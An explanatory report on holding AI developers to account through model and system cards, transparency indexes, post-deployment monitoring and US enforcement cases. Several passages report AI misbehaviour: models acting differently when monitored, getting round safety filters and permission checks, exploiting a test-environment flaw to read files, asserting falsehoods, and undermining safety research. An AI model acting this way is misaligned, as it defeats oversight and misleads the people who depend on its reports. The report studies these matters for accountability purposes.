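# Holding AI developers to account through statements before release and monitoring afterwards

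## What holding a developer to account requires

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems usually publish information about a system when they release it. This may be a model card, a short document giving a model's intended uses, test results and known limits, or a system card, which is longer and also covers the safeguards and risk tests of a whole product. After release, the system is used by people and for tasks that the developer did not choose, and the developer often keeps changing it. Post-deployment monitoring, by the developer or anyone else, means collecting evidence on how a released system behaves, how people use it and what harm it causes.

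Policymakers and researchers treat both statements before release and monitoring afterwards as ways of holding developers to account. How far either succeeds depends on what accountability means. *LAAF* (2026), a framework for products that run on language models, lists it among the most loosely used ideas in AI governance.

### Someone to answer to

Mark Bovens, in *Analysing and Assessing Accountability* (2007), defined accountability narrowly so that he could check whether public bodies in the European Union were accountable. He described it as a relation between an actor and a forum. The forum is whoever the actor has to answer to, such as a parliament, a court, an audit office or sometimes a journalist. The actor must explain and justify what it did. The forum can then ask questions and reach a judgement, and the actor may face consequences.

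The definition says "may" because a forum that examines the matter and approves has still held the actor to account, since it could have imposed consequences. The consequences do not have to be fines. They can include bad publicity or pressure from a third party, as when an ombudsman exposes waste and parliament then presses the minister. Transparency does not meet the definition, because a body can publish a great deal without anyone having the job of examining what it publishes.

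Bovens was writing about public officials, whose duty to answer comes with the office. A private developer's duty has to come from a statute, a contract or its own promise. The definition allows informal and even self-imposed duties, but it excludes an actor who is free to give whatever account it likes. That condition is hard to meet for documents that many developers publish voluntarily. *LAAF* applies the definition to AI products and lists the standards for judging the actor as a separate element. Those standards matter because a forum can do little with a chatbot's error rate until it knows what rate to expect. The 2024 *AI Accountability Policy Report* from the US National Telecommunications and Information Administration (NTIA), part of the Commerce Department, takes a similar approach. It describes a chain in which documents and access make independent evaluation possible, and evaluation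 leads to liability or regulation.

Holding a developer to account requires both a statement before release and monitoring afterwards. Suppose a developer sells a town's housing office a program that reads tenants' letters and moves the urgent ones to the top of the pile. The developer states in its documentation that the program identifies 95 of every 100 urgent letters. The real number may be 80, but if nobody at the office counts, the figure of 95 will go unchallenged for years. If the office does count but the developer documented no success rate, the office can complain about finding 80, and the developer can reply that 80 is good for this sort of program and that it never promised more.

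Once the office has both the claim and the count, it can point to 15 letters in every 100 that need explaining. But the developer has to explain them only if somebody can force it to, through a refund clause, a court or a regulator. The tenant whose letter about a broken boiler went unread for a month has no contract with the developer, and probably does not know that a program sorted the post.

### What a statement fixes

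A statement before release puts a dated claim on record before anyone knows how things will turn out, so later evidence can contradict it. For this to work, the claim must be specific. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for independent inspection of the most advanced developers, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) observe that checking claims achieves little when a company claims only that it thought about safety, or claims nothing. They want auditors to measure companies against outside standards as well, and they see disclosure rules as a way to ensure there is something to audit. Without such rules, companies have an incentive to publish vague documents, because these are harder to hold against them.

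NTIA's *AI System Disclosures* (2024) points out that when developers choose the format of a voluntary document, a reader cannot easily tell whether they left something out to obscure it or because they did not know it.

The date also matters because US consumer law treats false claims and unsupported claims as separate faults. Under the Federal Trade Commission's *Notice of Penalty Offenses Concerning Substantiation of Product Claims*, an advertiser breaks the law by making an objective product claim without having competent and reliable evidence for it at the time. If the housing program's developer had guessed 95 and been right, the claim would have been true but still unsupported. To establish that, someone has to see the developer's test records from before the release, which monitoring afterwards cannot supply.

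### Who can monitor, and what they can see

No one party holds every kind of evidence about a model after its release. *The Role of Governments in Increasing Interconnected Post-Deployment Monitoring of AI* (Stein, Bernardi and Dunlop, 2024) sorts this evidence into three kinds: which companies have built the model into their products, how people use those products, and what incidents and wider effects follow.

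The developer generally knows the most about the system itself, including which version is running and what its own tests found. *Open Problems in AI Incident Governance* (Sidhu, Scholefield and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual layers of automated checking: fast filters screen inputs and outputs as they pass, slower classifiers check whatever the filters flag, and periodic reviews of stored logs look for patterns that both missed. The developer mostly can't see what happens to a user after the conversation ends. It sees even less when another company hosts the model and business customers expect confidentiality, and it may see nothing when it publishes the model's weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, so that anyone can run a copy.

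A business customer such as the housing office knows what it uses the program for and which letters went astray, but it cannot look inside the model and may not learn that the supplier has altered it. European Union law requires business customers to monitor high-risk systems and keep the logs they control, as *The Law of Stop* (2026) sets out.

Users see only their own exchanges and can rarely tell whether others have the same problem. People affected by a system that someone else uses may see even less. Stein and Dunlop (2024), in *Safe beyond sale*, give the example of job applicants whom a recruiter's AI tool might reject because of their names. Yet Sidhu and colleagues note that when effects are diffuse, detection can depend entirely on reports from the people affected.

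Outside researchers mostly have the same access as any customer. Brundage and colleagues surveyed practice up to December 2025 and found that most evaluators could only send a model inputs and read its outputs, though a few had early or deeper access. Their assessments were one-off, and companies often updated systems without inviting them back. Brundage and colleagues also list what a company could open to an auditor, including versions of the model with few safeguards, system logs, board minutes, staff interviews and files of user complaints. Outsiders can see nearly all of this evidence only if the company invites them to or the law compels the company to provide it.

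Public authorities have the particular advantage that they can compel developers to share data, where a legislature has granted that power. Voluntary cooperation is quicker to arrange, but Stein and colleagues warn that it depends on goodwill and that the companies most willing to share may not be typical. An authority that can demand data must still know enough to ask for the right data. Powers can also be split between bodies, as in the EU, where a panel of experts may raise an alert about a dangerous model but, according to *The Law of Stop*, gets compulsory access only if the European Commission steps in.

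Two available figures on who notices when something goes wrong look far apart. Sidhu and colleagues cite an analysis which found that people, rather than automated monitors, reported 38.3 per cent of production incidents in generative AI cloud services. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, examined 480 incidents from 2020 to 2026 and found that internal monitoring had detected only 24 (5 per cent). The rest came to light through journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases.

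The gap is partly due to sampling. The 480 incidents come from the AI Incident Database, a public collection that relies largely on press reports, and the press seldom hears about a fault that a company catches and repairs quietly. The 5 per cent therefore describes failures that became public, and is a poor guide to how many failures companies catch. Mumtaz and colleagues also report that 87.5 per cent of the internally detected incidents showed at least partial compliance with the EU's monitoring duty, against 5.3 per cent of the others. They give this contrast too much weight, because their coding used the method of detection as one of its signs of compliance, which itself produced some of the difference.

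### What monitoring covers, according to NIST

The fullest survey of the practical difficulties is *Challenges to the Monitoring of Deployed AI Systems*, report AI 800-4 from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), by Rao, Keller and colleagues (2026). It draws on a review of 87 papers and three workshops held in April and May 2025. The first workshop had 33 federal experts, the second had 26 participants from universities, civil society and industry, and the third had 157 members of a NIST consortium. (These add up to 216, although the report gives the total as over 250.) Two reviewers sorted the participants' remarks and extracts from the papers into six categories of monitoring, and collected the obstacles people raised under each.

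| Category | What it asks | A difficulty that came up |
|---|---|---|
| Functionality | Does the system continue to work as intended? | Correct answers to check against are scarce, so gradual decline is hard to spot |
| Operational | Does the service stay consistent across its infrastructure? | Logs lie scattered over many machines |
| Human factors | Is the system transparent to people, and is its output good? | Researchers know little about how users change their behaviour around a system |
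| Security | Can the system withstand attack and misuse? | A model may behave differently when it detects monitoring |
| Compliance | Does the system follow laws, standards and directives? | Many organisations do not track breaches of their own terms of service |
| Large-scale impacts | Does the system promote human flourishing? | Harm spread thinly over thousands of people may never register as an incident |

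Other problems affect all six. Participants wanted trusted standards for methods and tools but could not find them. Information about incidents is not shared well between companies, and those who hold it often have reasons to withhold it, such as legal exposure, trade secrets and promises of privacy to customers. Monitoring costs money and needs staff who are hard to hire, while competitors are releasing new versions quickly.

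The workshops and papers record what practitioners say they find difficult, but Rao and colleagues did not measure how well any company monitors its systems. The entries most relevant to accountability are among the open questions. Participants asked who should monitor, and how far anyone can trust a company's internal checks on its own compliance. One asked, "If anything is found, who can act on it?", which is a question about what Bovens calls the forum.

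### Five kinds of failure

Five kinds of failure are worth distinguishing because they differ in what it takes to expose them. The letter-sorting program can illustrate all five.

- An untrue or unsupported statement. The program catches 80 urgent letters in 100 where the developer wrote 95, or the developer wrote 95 without measuring.
- Use outside the intended use, which is the purpose, users and conditions for which the developer says the system is suitable. The developer specified typed letters, and the office feeds in handwritten ones.
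- A fault present at release but not tested for. The program reads only the first page, and every letter in the developer's test set was one page long.
- A change after release. The developer substitutes a cheaper model in March, and a program that did catch 95 letters in 100 now catches 80.
- Harm during internal use, before any release. While the company's own staff are trying the program out on real letters, it forwards a tenant's medical details to a stranger.

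Showing that a developer's statement is untrue requires external validation, which means testing on data the developer did not choose. If the system changes after release, a dated record of versions is also needed, because findings about the old version no longer hold. Brundage and colleagues think that an audit's conclusions can become misleading within days or weeks. A claim should be judged by whether it was true on the day the developer published it. If a later change made it false, the failure lies in the change and in leaving the old claim uncorrected.

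With the one-page fault, comparing the developer's claims with the facts may reveal no discrepancy, because the developer reported its test honestly and the problem appears only with longer letters. When a customer uses the system in a way the developer did not intend, holding the developer to account requires deciding who is to blame as well as gathering evidence. A customer who ignores a clear limit carries some of the blame, but NTIA describes model cards as covering unintended uses that the developer could have predicted, so a developer that doesn't mention an obvious misuse can also be at fault.

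The usual arrangements for accountability are least suited to models that a developer uses internally. There may be no public statement yet and no outside user to complain, and Sidhu and colleagues, like most writers on monitoring, have it begin when a system goes into production. Brundage and colleagues argue for auditing the whole company partly because a model can do harm without ever reaching a customer.

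### Five questions for any case

The same questions apply to every kind of failure: what the developer had stated, what happened, who noticed, how long it took them to notice, and what consequences, if any, the developer faced.

The day a fault begins, the day somebody first notices it, the day the developer acknowledges it and the day it stops can be months apart. Sidhu and colleagues found that the European Commission's reporting template asks for an incident's "end date" without defining it, so one company could give the day of the repair and another the day the harm ceased. The most important interval for accountability runs from the start of the fault to the moment when someone outside the company could ask about it.

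Consequences for the developer are also a narrower category than the developer's later actions. A repair ends the harm, but it doesn't by itself involve anyone judging the developer. An apology, compensation, a lost contract, a regulator's order or a fine comes closer to a consequence in Bovens's sense, as does an inquiry that clears the developer.

Often there is no public reply at all. In *From Incidents to Insights*, Richards, Benn and Zilka (2025) studied 962 entries in the AI Incident Database. Its editors began recording formal public responses from the companies or people allegedly responsible in 2023, and only 5.8 per cent of the incidents added since then had one. Knowing who was responsible did not seem to help, since many incidents in which a large technology company had both built and operated the system drew few or no formal responses. Richards and colleagues acknowledge that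 the database leans heavily towards incidents the press covers, so the percentage does not apply to AI failures in general. But these incidents had already attracted public attention, so the pressure to respond should have been greater than usual.

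## What model cards and system cards tell the public, and what they leave out

In about seven years, developers' public documents have grown from a page or two per model to more than 200 pages for some products. Developers still decide what to include, except for what a few recent laws require.

### From supplier declarations to system cards

Two proposals from around 2019 set the pattern. At IBM, Matthew Arnold and colleagues borrowed the idea of a supplier's declaration of conformity, in which a manufacturer (of telephones, say) states that its own product meets a published standard. Their *FactSheets* would describe an AI service's purpose, performance, safety, security and origin. But AI services had hardly any standards to meet, so a FactSheet was closer to a list of answers to sensible questions.

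In *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (2019), Margaret Mitchell and colleagues, mostly at Google, proposed a one- or two-page record for each trained model. It would list the model's intended uses and those the developer considered out of scope. It would also break test results down by group, so that a good average for a face-analysis model would not hide a high error rate for, say, older men.

Both formats describe a system at one moment. In *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), Thomas Gilbert and colleagues argued that this is not enough for systems that keep learning from the people they affect. A video service that trains its recommendations to maximise viewing time changes what people watch, then trains on their changed habits. In a reward report, the designers state what they told the system to optimise and how they would notice if that went wrong. They revise the report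 and log the revision whenever the system or their assumptions change. If the developer of the housing office's letter-sorting program had kept a reward report, it would have added a dated entry in March, when it switched to a cheaper model.

The large developers adopted system cards rather than reward reports. OpenAI published a system card for GPT-4 in March 2023, and several of its rivals now issue them with their major models.

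### One system card, and who could contradict it

Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 (1 September 2026) is one of the fuller examples. The two names refer to the same model. Fable 5.1 is on general sale, with filters that block risky requests in fields such as biology and hacking. Mythos 5.1 has looser filters, and only vetted customers can use it directly.

The card has about 30 pages on the catastrophic risks covered by Anthropic's safety framework, the company's published rules on which risks to test for and what to do at each level of risk. It has another 14 pages on hacking, about 30 on harmful requests and the misuse of AI agents, nearly 50 on alignment (whether the model behaves as its developer intends), 27 on the model's own welfare, and 40 on its capabilities. It describes the training data in less than one page.

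A sentence in the card can only hold Anthropic to something if somebody is in a position to contradict it.

| What Anthropic states | Who could show it to be false | How |
|---|---|---|
| The model's knowledge ends in June 2026 | Any user | Ask about later events with web search switched off |
| Its web crawler follows site owners' instructions on which pages to leave alone | A website owner | Find visits to forbidden pages in the server's logs |
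| On agentic coding tests it equals or beats Fable 5 at about half the cost per task | A customer with a large enough budget | Run the public tests on both models |
| During outside testing it used a flaw in its test environment to read files elsewhere, an incident of low severity | The outside tester | Publish its own account |
| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights | Staff, or an auditor with access to the weights | Compare the two |
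| In internal use it got round safety filters or permission checks in under 0.01 per cent of monitored outputs | Staff, or an authority that can demand the logs | Recount |
| The risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment is low | Nobody directly | Experts can only dispute the reasoning |

Most of the claims that any outsider can test are the less important ones. On training data, outsiders can check little beyond the crawler's behaviour. The rest of the description is a "proprietary mix" of web pages, public and private datasets and text from other models, which nobody could contradict without a leak or a court order. Anthropic also writes that it conducts "due diligence" on its data, which would be hard to disprove even with full access because the phrase doesn't specify a standard.

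The 0.01 per cent figure could still mean many cases. If Anthropic monitored 50 million outputs, it would allow for up to 5,000, and the monitoring may have missed others. Anthropic says its monitoring found no long-running deception and no deliberate underperformance in tests. But it also reports that the model is among the most capable it has tested at completing covert side tasks undetected, and takes this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor. That is a reason to rely less on what the monitoring found. Still, these pages are a rare public account of failures during internal use. The public has them because Anthropic went on to release the model.

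Readers can dispute the risk judgements but have no simple way to test them. Anthropic judges, "with some uncertainty", that the model could meaningfully help someone with basic technical training to make a known chemical or biological weapon, but could not replace the rare experts that a new weapon would require. It also raised its rating of misalignment risk from "very low" to "low", citing recent incidents in hacking tests. Several years without a catastrophe would fit either rating. It is easier to hold Anthropic to the change of rating than to the rating itself, because the change has a date and a stated reason, and the company would have to explain reversing it.

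Anthropic ran most of the tests itself. It also brought in outsiders, including METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do. Anthropic reports that METR's findings agreed with its own view that the model is still well below the level of Anthropic's human researchers.

The card also reports that the model gave undesirable answers to single harmful requests somewhat more often than recent Claude models did, and that it was more willing to follow instructions to assert things it knew to be false when it judged the harm to be small. A company has little reason to invent unfavorable results, so these are more believable than its record scores.

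Readers may still miss a bad result that a card reports if it is in the wrong place. *CAISS analysis of Anthropics system card for Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, from the Norwegian research institute Simula, reviews the card for the previous version and compares it with four older Anthropic cards and with cards from OpenAI and Google. The card under review included a test by the UK's AI Security Institute in which Mythos 5 was about seven times as likely as older versions to undermine safety research tasks. Anthropic printed the result beneath a reassuring headline. The reviewers call this the clearest sign that the card presents the model as better than the evidence shows.

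The reviewers also found that outsiders cannot reproduce several of the strongest test scores, because the scores depend on in-house software, very large computing budgets or settings that Anthropic does not offer to customers. Simula found similar practices at the other two companies, and credits Anthropic with disclosing more than they do about how its models compare with competitors' and about test answers that had leaked into the training data. It also notes that Anthropic had stopped giving some details about those leaks. The reviewers read the documents but did not test the models, so they cannot establish whether the scores are wrong.

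OpenAI gives a similar example in its safety overview for GPT-6 Astra. It ran a simulation on more than 54,000 tasks from its staff's use of Codex, its coding agent. Astra drew about half as many flags for more serious misaligned behaviour as Sol, an earlier model. The sample is large and the comparison is useful, but the tasks are internal, so outsiders cannot repeat the simulation or examine what was flagged.

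Developers can correct a card after publishing it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Fable 5 and Mythos 5 came out on 9 June, and a changelog dated two days later lists mislabelled charts and a wrong setting for one test. It also records that an earlier text had described the first version of a set of safeguards. Readers can use a log like this to see what the company originally claimed, which they couldn't do if it made corrections silently.

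Each card is current only briefly. By 11 November, Mowshowitz (2026), in *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, was already reviewing the next one, the third in about five months. He concentrates on what is new. The section numbers he cites largely match those in September's card, so a regular reader can compare editions. A separate problem is that a card may not describe the version customers are using on a given day.

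### How much companies publish

Most companies publish less than Anthropic. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (Wan, Klyman and colleagues, December 2025) measures how much less. It is the third and latest edition of a yearly survey of companies that make foundation models, the large models on which others build products.

The researchers scored each company's leading model on 100 questions, giving a point for each adequate disclosure. Thirty-four questions concern what went into the model, such as data and computing power, 30 concern the model and its release, and 36 concern its use afterwards. The researchers asked 23 companies to submit a report, and seven did. For six others, they gathered public information themselves with the help of an AI agent. They did not score the remaining ten, which include Apple, Microsoft and Nvidia. Two people scored every answer separately and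 agreed 89.4 per cent of the time. Companies could then contest their scores or add information, which raised the scores by almost ten points on average.

A company gets a point for disclosing something, whether or not the disclosure is true or reflects well on the company. Wan and colleagues sometimes gave a point to a company that said it did not have the information and named the supplier that did.

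IBM scored 95, the highest in the index's history, and xAI and Midjourney tied for last place with 14. The average was 40.7, usually quoted as 40, down from 58 in 2024. Stanford HAI's *Transparency in AI is on the Decline* (2025), written by four members of the team, presented the drop as a decline in transparency but noted that the criteria had changed.

The average fell mostly because the researchers scored a different set of companies. Alibaba, DeepSeek, Midjourney and xAI entered the index for the first time and averaged 21.5. Five developers that had averaged about 63 in the 2024 edition dropped out. The average for the nine companies in both editions fell from about 55 to about 49, which accounts for roughly six of the 17 points. According to the project's website, Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), seven of the nine fell and two, IBM and Writer, rose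 significantly. Mistral lost 37 points and Meta lost 29.

Even those six points don't show that the nine companies had become more secretive, because the questions had changed too. Of the 100 questions, nine stayed the same, 55 were new, and the researchers had reworded, split or merged the other 36. Many became stricter. In 2024 a company could earn a point for a vague account of its model's abilities, such as "text generation". In 2025 it had to list the abilities it had trained for in the last stages of development.

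Companies also cooperated less. Mistral and Anthropic wrote their own reports in 2024 but not in 2025, which probably lowered their scores, since a company can use its report to publish information for the first time. Among all the companies the researchers approached, the number that agreed to report fell from 14 to seven, and the share from 74 to 30 per cent. This is better evidence of a decline than the average score, because it does not depend on the wording of the questions. Cases where a company stopped publishing particular information are also better evidence. For example, AI21 Labs published its training compute, energy use and carbon emissions in 2024 but not in 2025.

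The scores by topic are more useful for accountability than the overall average. Companies earned 15 per cent of the available points on the properties of their training data, 25 per cent on usage data, 26 per cent on computing power and 29 per cent on the model's impact. They did much better on matters that customers need or the law already covers, such as acceptable-use policies, where they earned 69 per cent.

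Twelve of the 13 companies published test results for their model's capabilities, but only four (AI21 Labs, Anthropic, IBM and OpenAI) tested for risks before release and published the results at release. Only AI21 Labs and IBM provided the code and prompts an outsider would need to repeat the capability tests. No company adequately disclosed how much its training data overlapped with the test questions, so readers cannot tell how much of a high score comes from answers the model had already seen.

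### What companies publish about use and harm

The low scores for usage and impact concern the period after release, when monitoring should produce evidence. Partnership on AI's *2026 Transparency Report on Foundation Model Impacts* (2026) covers only that period. Partnership on AI is a non-profit whose members include large AI companies. It reviewed more than 150 papers, articles, websites and reports to see what 13 model providers disclose about the effects of their models, and rated the leading providers and the rest separately on four practices.

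The leaders have made "significant" progress on publishing how people use their models, the best rating on the list. They rate "moderate" on reporting incidents and breaches of their policies, while the rest of the field rates "limited". Both groups rate "moderate" on sharing research into wider social effects and on sharing user feedback. These ratings are judgements in words, so they don't show how large the gaps are.

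The public has more information than ever about how people use AI and how that may affect jobs, but it still cannot tell how common harms and serious incidents are. Providers report child sexual abuse material that their systems generate or receive, but the extent of other misuse is unknown. They voluntarily disclose some security incidents but often overlook broader harm to users and society. When they ask for feedback, they prioritize security over other safety concerns.

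A developer can therefore publish a lot about how people use its model without publishing any figure that others could use to check its safety claims. Partnership on AI adds that, under new laws and voluntary commitments, developers increasingly share information in private. That may be enough for a regulator with the power to act, but the tenant and the housing office don't get to see the information.

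### Late and missing documents

Google released an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public on 25 March 2025 but did not publish a model card until mid-April, about three weeks later. Google had publicly committed to releasing such documents, and British lawmakers raised the delay that summer. Stanford HAI describes both the model card and the technical report as significantly delayed.

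Outsiders could spot the failure in this case without access to the model, because the release date and the commitment were both public. But the commitment was voluntary and set no penalty. The lawmakers could ask questions and create bad publicity, which is a mild consequence in Bovens's broad sense. A company can also call a release "experimental" and argue that full documents are not yet due, even when anyone can use the model.

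Meta released Llama 4 in April 2025 without a technical report, although it had published a long paper on Llama 3 the year before. It published a model card, which included an estimate of the emissions from training. Meta seems to have stopped a voluntary practice rather than broken a promise, and a forum has weaker grounds for holding a company to account when the company made no commitment. Meta's score in the index fell from 60 to 31 that year, partly for reasons that affected every company.

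According to China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026), the research firm SemiAnalysis examined 857 models that nine leading Chinese companies released between 2021 and mid-September 2026. It found no safety disclosure at all for 813 of them. It could match published safety results to 31, and only nine of those had results available by launch. The companies may have run tests privately. The count also includes years when few developers anywhere published such results, so it is weak evidence of how Chinese companies compare with American ones today.

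*OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* (Forlini, 2026) reports a watchdog group's claim that OpenAI failed to publish risk assessments it had committed to.

### Why buyers do not force companies to disclose

According to a well-known economic argument, gaps like these should close without any law. In separate 1981 papers, Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed that when sellers can prove the quality of their product, buyers will assume the worst of any seller who stays silent, so nearly every seller will disclose that quality.

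Suppose many developers sell models whose quality scores are spread evenly from 0 to 100. Each developer knows its own score and can publish it, with proof, at no cost. Buyers pay according to the score they expect.

If nobody publishes, buyers expect a score of 50 from everyone. Every developer above 50 then loses by staying silent, so they all publish. The developers still silent have scores between 0 and 50, so buyers now expect 25 from them. A developer with a score of 40 benefited from silence when buyers expected 50, but now it publishes too, along with everyone else above 25. The score buyers expect from silent developers drops to 12.5, then to about 6 and then to about 3. In the end, only a developer with a score of 0 has no reason to publish.

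The argument relies on several assumptions, and AI breaks most of them.

Developers will all publish only if publishing does them no harm. Suppose each one that publishes loses the equivalent of 10 points, through legal risk or secrets that rivals can use. A developer with a score of 20 would be left with 10. If everyone below 20 stays silent, buyers expect a score of 10 from silent developers, so this developer gains nothing by publishing and those below it would lose. If the loss is 30 points, everyone below 60 stays silent, and at 50 or more nobody publishes. Wan and colleagues point out that copyright lawsuits discourage companies from describing their training data, and that published risk results could help people who sue over harm.

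Buyers also have to know that a silent developer has a score to hide. Suppose half the developers never ran the test, and buyers can't tell which half. Buyers then judge silence less harshly, because a silent developer may have no score. Developers that tested and scored below about 41 stay silent, and buyers expect about 41 from every silent developer. A developer that scored 10 therefore gains about 31 points in buyers' estimates by staying silent. The public has the same problem with the 813 Chinese releases, since outsiders don't know which of them had safety tests. A rule requiring every developer to run a given test would remove this excuse for silence.

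The third assumption is that developers can prove their claims. A developer that chooses its own test and settings may be able to advertise an 80 for a model that deserves a 40, which gives buyers reason to distrust an accurate 80 as well. The scores that outsiders could not reproduce in Simula's review may all be correct, but they are not the kind of proof the argument requires.

Finally, buyers must care about what the developer leaves out. A firm that wants a coding model will think less of a supplier with no coding results, and developers do publish those. It has less reason to think less of a supplier that says nothing about harm to other people. The tenant in the housing office example cares a great deal about such harm, but she isn't the buyer. This may be part of why 12 companies in the index published capability results and only four published risk results at release.

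Some evidence suggests that attentive buyers make developers more transparent. The three highest scorers, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, which tend to have lawyers and purchasing departments that read documents. But all three also wrote their own reports for the index, which tends to raise scores, and another company declined to take part, saying that this sort of transparency does not suit a firm that sells to businesses.

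Wan and colleagues give more weight to company choice. On nearly every major topic, some companies scored close to zero and others close to full marks, so the market neither forced companies to disclose nor stopped them. For many of the topics on which companies disclose least, the researchers do not expect market forces to improve disclosure.

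## Accuracy claims checked by authorities and outside researchers

A public authority can sometimes ask a developer for proof when buyers do not. In the United States, authorities have mostly relied on general laws against deceptive selling, which apply to an error rate on a software company's website just as they apply to claims about other products.

### Fewer than one severe error in 100,000

Pieces Technologies, a Dallas company, sells hospitals a system that reads patients' records and summarises their condition and treatment for staff. Such systems sometimes hallucinate, producing statements with no basis in the record. Pieces advertised a "severe hallucination rate" of "<1 per 100,000". According to Fierce Healthcare's *Texas attorney general, Pieces Technologies settle allegations of inaccurate generative AI advertising*, it also advertised a "critical hallucination rate" of less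 than 0.001 per cent, which is the same number written as a percentage.

In September 2024 Ken Paxton, the attorney general of Texas, announced a settlement with Pieces. At least four major hospitals in the state had been sending the company patient data in real time. In its press release, the Texas Attorney General's office (2024) called the company's accuracy figures "likely inaccurate" and said they might have deceived the hospitals. The office did not give its own error rate or name any injured patient or any hospital that had complained. Pieces agreed to disclose its products' accuracy truthfully and to make sure that hospital staff understand how far to rely on them.

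*AI company disputes AG Paxton's press release over agreement* (Legal Newsline, 2024) reports that Pieces denied wrongdoing, maintained that its published hallucination rate was accurate and accused Paxton's office of misrepresenting the agreement. The agreement is an "assurance of voluntary compliance", a formal promise to the attorney general. The company says it covers only how Pieces reports hallucination rates and does not mention safety. It expires after five years, and the attorney general can end it after one. Pieces paid no penalty, although Texas law allows up to $10,000 per violation, according to *Texas Attorney General Settles with Healthcare AI Firm Over False Claims* (Privacy World, 2024).

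The company also pointed out that the industry has no common scale for grading hallucinations in clinical summaries, so it had developed its own. This is a reasonable answer to the charge that it ignored a standard, but it also makes the advertised rate harder to check. A hospital that finds a wrong dose in a summary cannot tell whether the error counts as severe unless it knows how Pieces defines "severe".

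### How many outputs the claim would need

Suppose that every output has the same probability *p* of containing a severe error, and that errors occur independently. The chance that *n* outputs contain no severe error is then (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A tester who finds none wants to know how high *p* could still be. By the usual convention, the tester rules out any value of *p* that would have given a clean result less than 5 per cent of the time. The highest value left satisfies

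(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives *n* ln(1 − *p*) = ln 0.05, which is about −3. When *p* is small, ln(1 − *p*) is approximately −*p*, so *p* is about 3/*n*. Statisticians call this the rule of three. A hundred clean outputs show only that the error rate is probably below 3 per cent. To support a claim that the rate of severe errors is below 1 in 100,000, a tester needs about 300,000 outputs with no severe error, or about 474,000 if one severe error turns up.

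If a nurse takes five minutes to compare a summary with the patient's record, 300,000 comparisons would take 25,000 hours, or more than 12 years of full-time work. A nurse who overlooks half of the severe errors would have to check twice as many summaries to give the same assurance.

Pieces had enough summaries to check. Fierce Healthcare reports that the company had recently announced a total of more than 5.4 million. At exactly 1 severe error per 100,000 summaries, about 54 of them would contain one. If the rate were instead per statement, and a typical summary had 20 statements, the same advertised figure would allow about 1,080 severe errors.

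Disproving such a claim takes much less work than proving it. Suppose a hospital checks 1,000 summaries chosen at random. If the advertised rate is true, the chance of finding any severe errors is about 1 per cent, so finding one would be strong evidence against the claim. If the hospital found none, it could conclude only that the rate is probably below 3 in 1,000, or 300 times the advertised figure. An error that a doctor happens to notice is weaker evidence than one from a random sample, because nobody knows how many summaries doctors had read without finding anything wrong.

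The same arithmetic limits what a developer can find before release. A fault that occurs once in 10,000 conversations has about a 26 per cent chance (1 − 0.9999³⁰⁰⁰) of appearing in a test of 3,000, so about three in four careful developers running that test would miss it. A developer would have to test about 30,000 conversations for a 95 per cent chance of seeing it. If the released product handles a million conversations a day, the fault will occur about 100 times on the first day.

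These calculations hold only if the test cases are typical of real use. A summarising system might make no severe errors on short, routine hospital stays but make one in every 1,000 summaries for patients with long, complicated histories. If those patients account for 2 per cent of summaries, the overall rate would be 1 in 50,000, twice what Pieces advertised. A test that used only routine stays would find no severe errors, even with three million summaries. A test of 300,000 summaries also provides far less evidence than 300,000 independent trials if the summaries describe only 3,000 patients, because a record that leads to an error once will probably do so again.

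### A detector tested on the wrong kind of text

Workado, an Arizona company formerly called Content at Scale AI, sold a tool for detecting AI-written text, at $49 a month for unlimited use. It advertised that the tool could tell human from AI writing with 98.3 per cent accuracy and had been trained on material that included blog posts and Wikipedia entries. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, issued its final complaint and order against the company in August 2025.

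According to the complaint in the FTC's *In the Matter of Workado, LLC*, the company had not built the model behind the tool or tested it on the kind of text its customers submitted. Students in Norway had built the model for an undergraduate thesis and put it online for anyone to use. They had named it "RoBERTa-academic-detector" and trained it on research abstracts, half written by people and half by ChatGPT.

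| Figure | What it measures |
|---|---|
| 98.3% | Accuracy that Workado advertised for text in general |
| 98.2% | Accuracy the students published for research abstracts |
| 74.5% | Their best accuracy on a mix of human and AI-written non-academic text |
| 53.2% | Share of AI-written non-academic texts that the model identified |

The students disclosed this limit. In *Machine-generated text-detection by fine-tuning of language models*, Sivesind and Winje (2023) labelled the 98.2 per cent an "in-domain" result, meaning the test texts were the same kind as the training texts. They also trained a version on a mixture of sources. Its F1 score, a measure that counts both misses and false alarms and has a maximum of 1, was 0.997 on Wikipedia text but 0.829 on research abstracts. The model's documentation therefore warned buyers of the limit, but Workado left the warning out when it resold the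 model.

The FTC's account of the figures was also slightly wrong. In announcing the case, the FTC gave 53 per cent as the tool's accuracy on general text and compared it to a coin toss. But in the complaint, 53.2 per cent is the share of AI-written texts that the model caught, which doesn't measure how it treated human writing. If that figure and the 74.5 per cent came from one test with equal numbers of human and AI texts, the model correctly passed about 96 per cent of the human ones, whereas a coin would have passed half. The comparison is fairer for marketers who wanted to know whether a detector would flag their AI-written copy, since this one would miss it about half the time. Even at 74.5 per cent accuracy, the tool made 15 times as many errors as Workado advertised.

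Customers could easily have found the problem themselves by testing the detector on 20 AI-written texts. If it caught 98 per cent of such texts, the chance of it missing three or more out of 20 would be less than 1 per cent. At a catch rate of 53 per cent, it would miss about nine. Yet Workado's advertisements with the 98.3 per cent claim were online by October 2023, and the company ran similar claims until about June 2024. The FTC announced its proposed settlement in April 2025.

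Workado neither admitted nor denied the allegations and paid no fine. The FTC's 20-year order requires competent and reliable evidence for any claim the company makes about how well its detectors work. Workado must keep its test data and a record of why that data suits the way customers will use the product, which addresses the original fault. It must also email its subscribers about the settlement and report on its compliance. Each later violation could cost up to $53,088.

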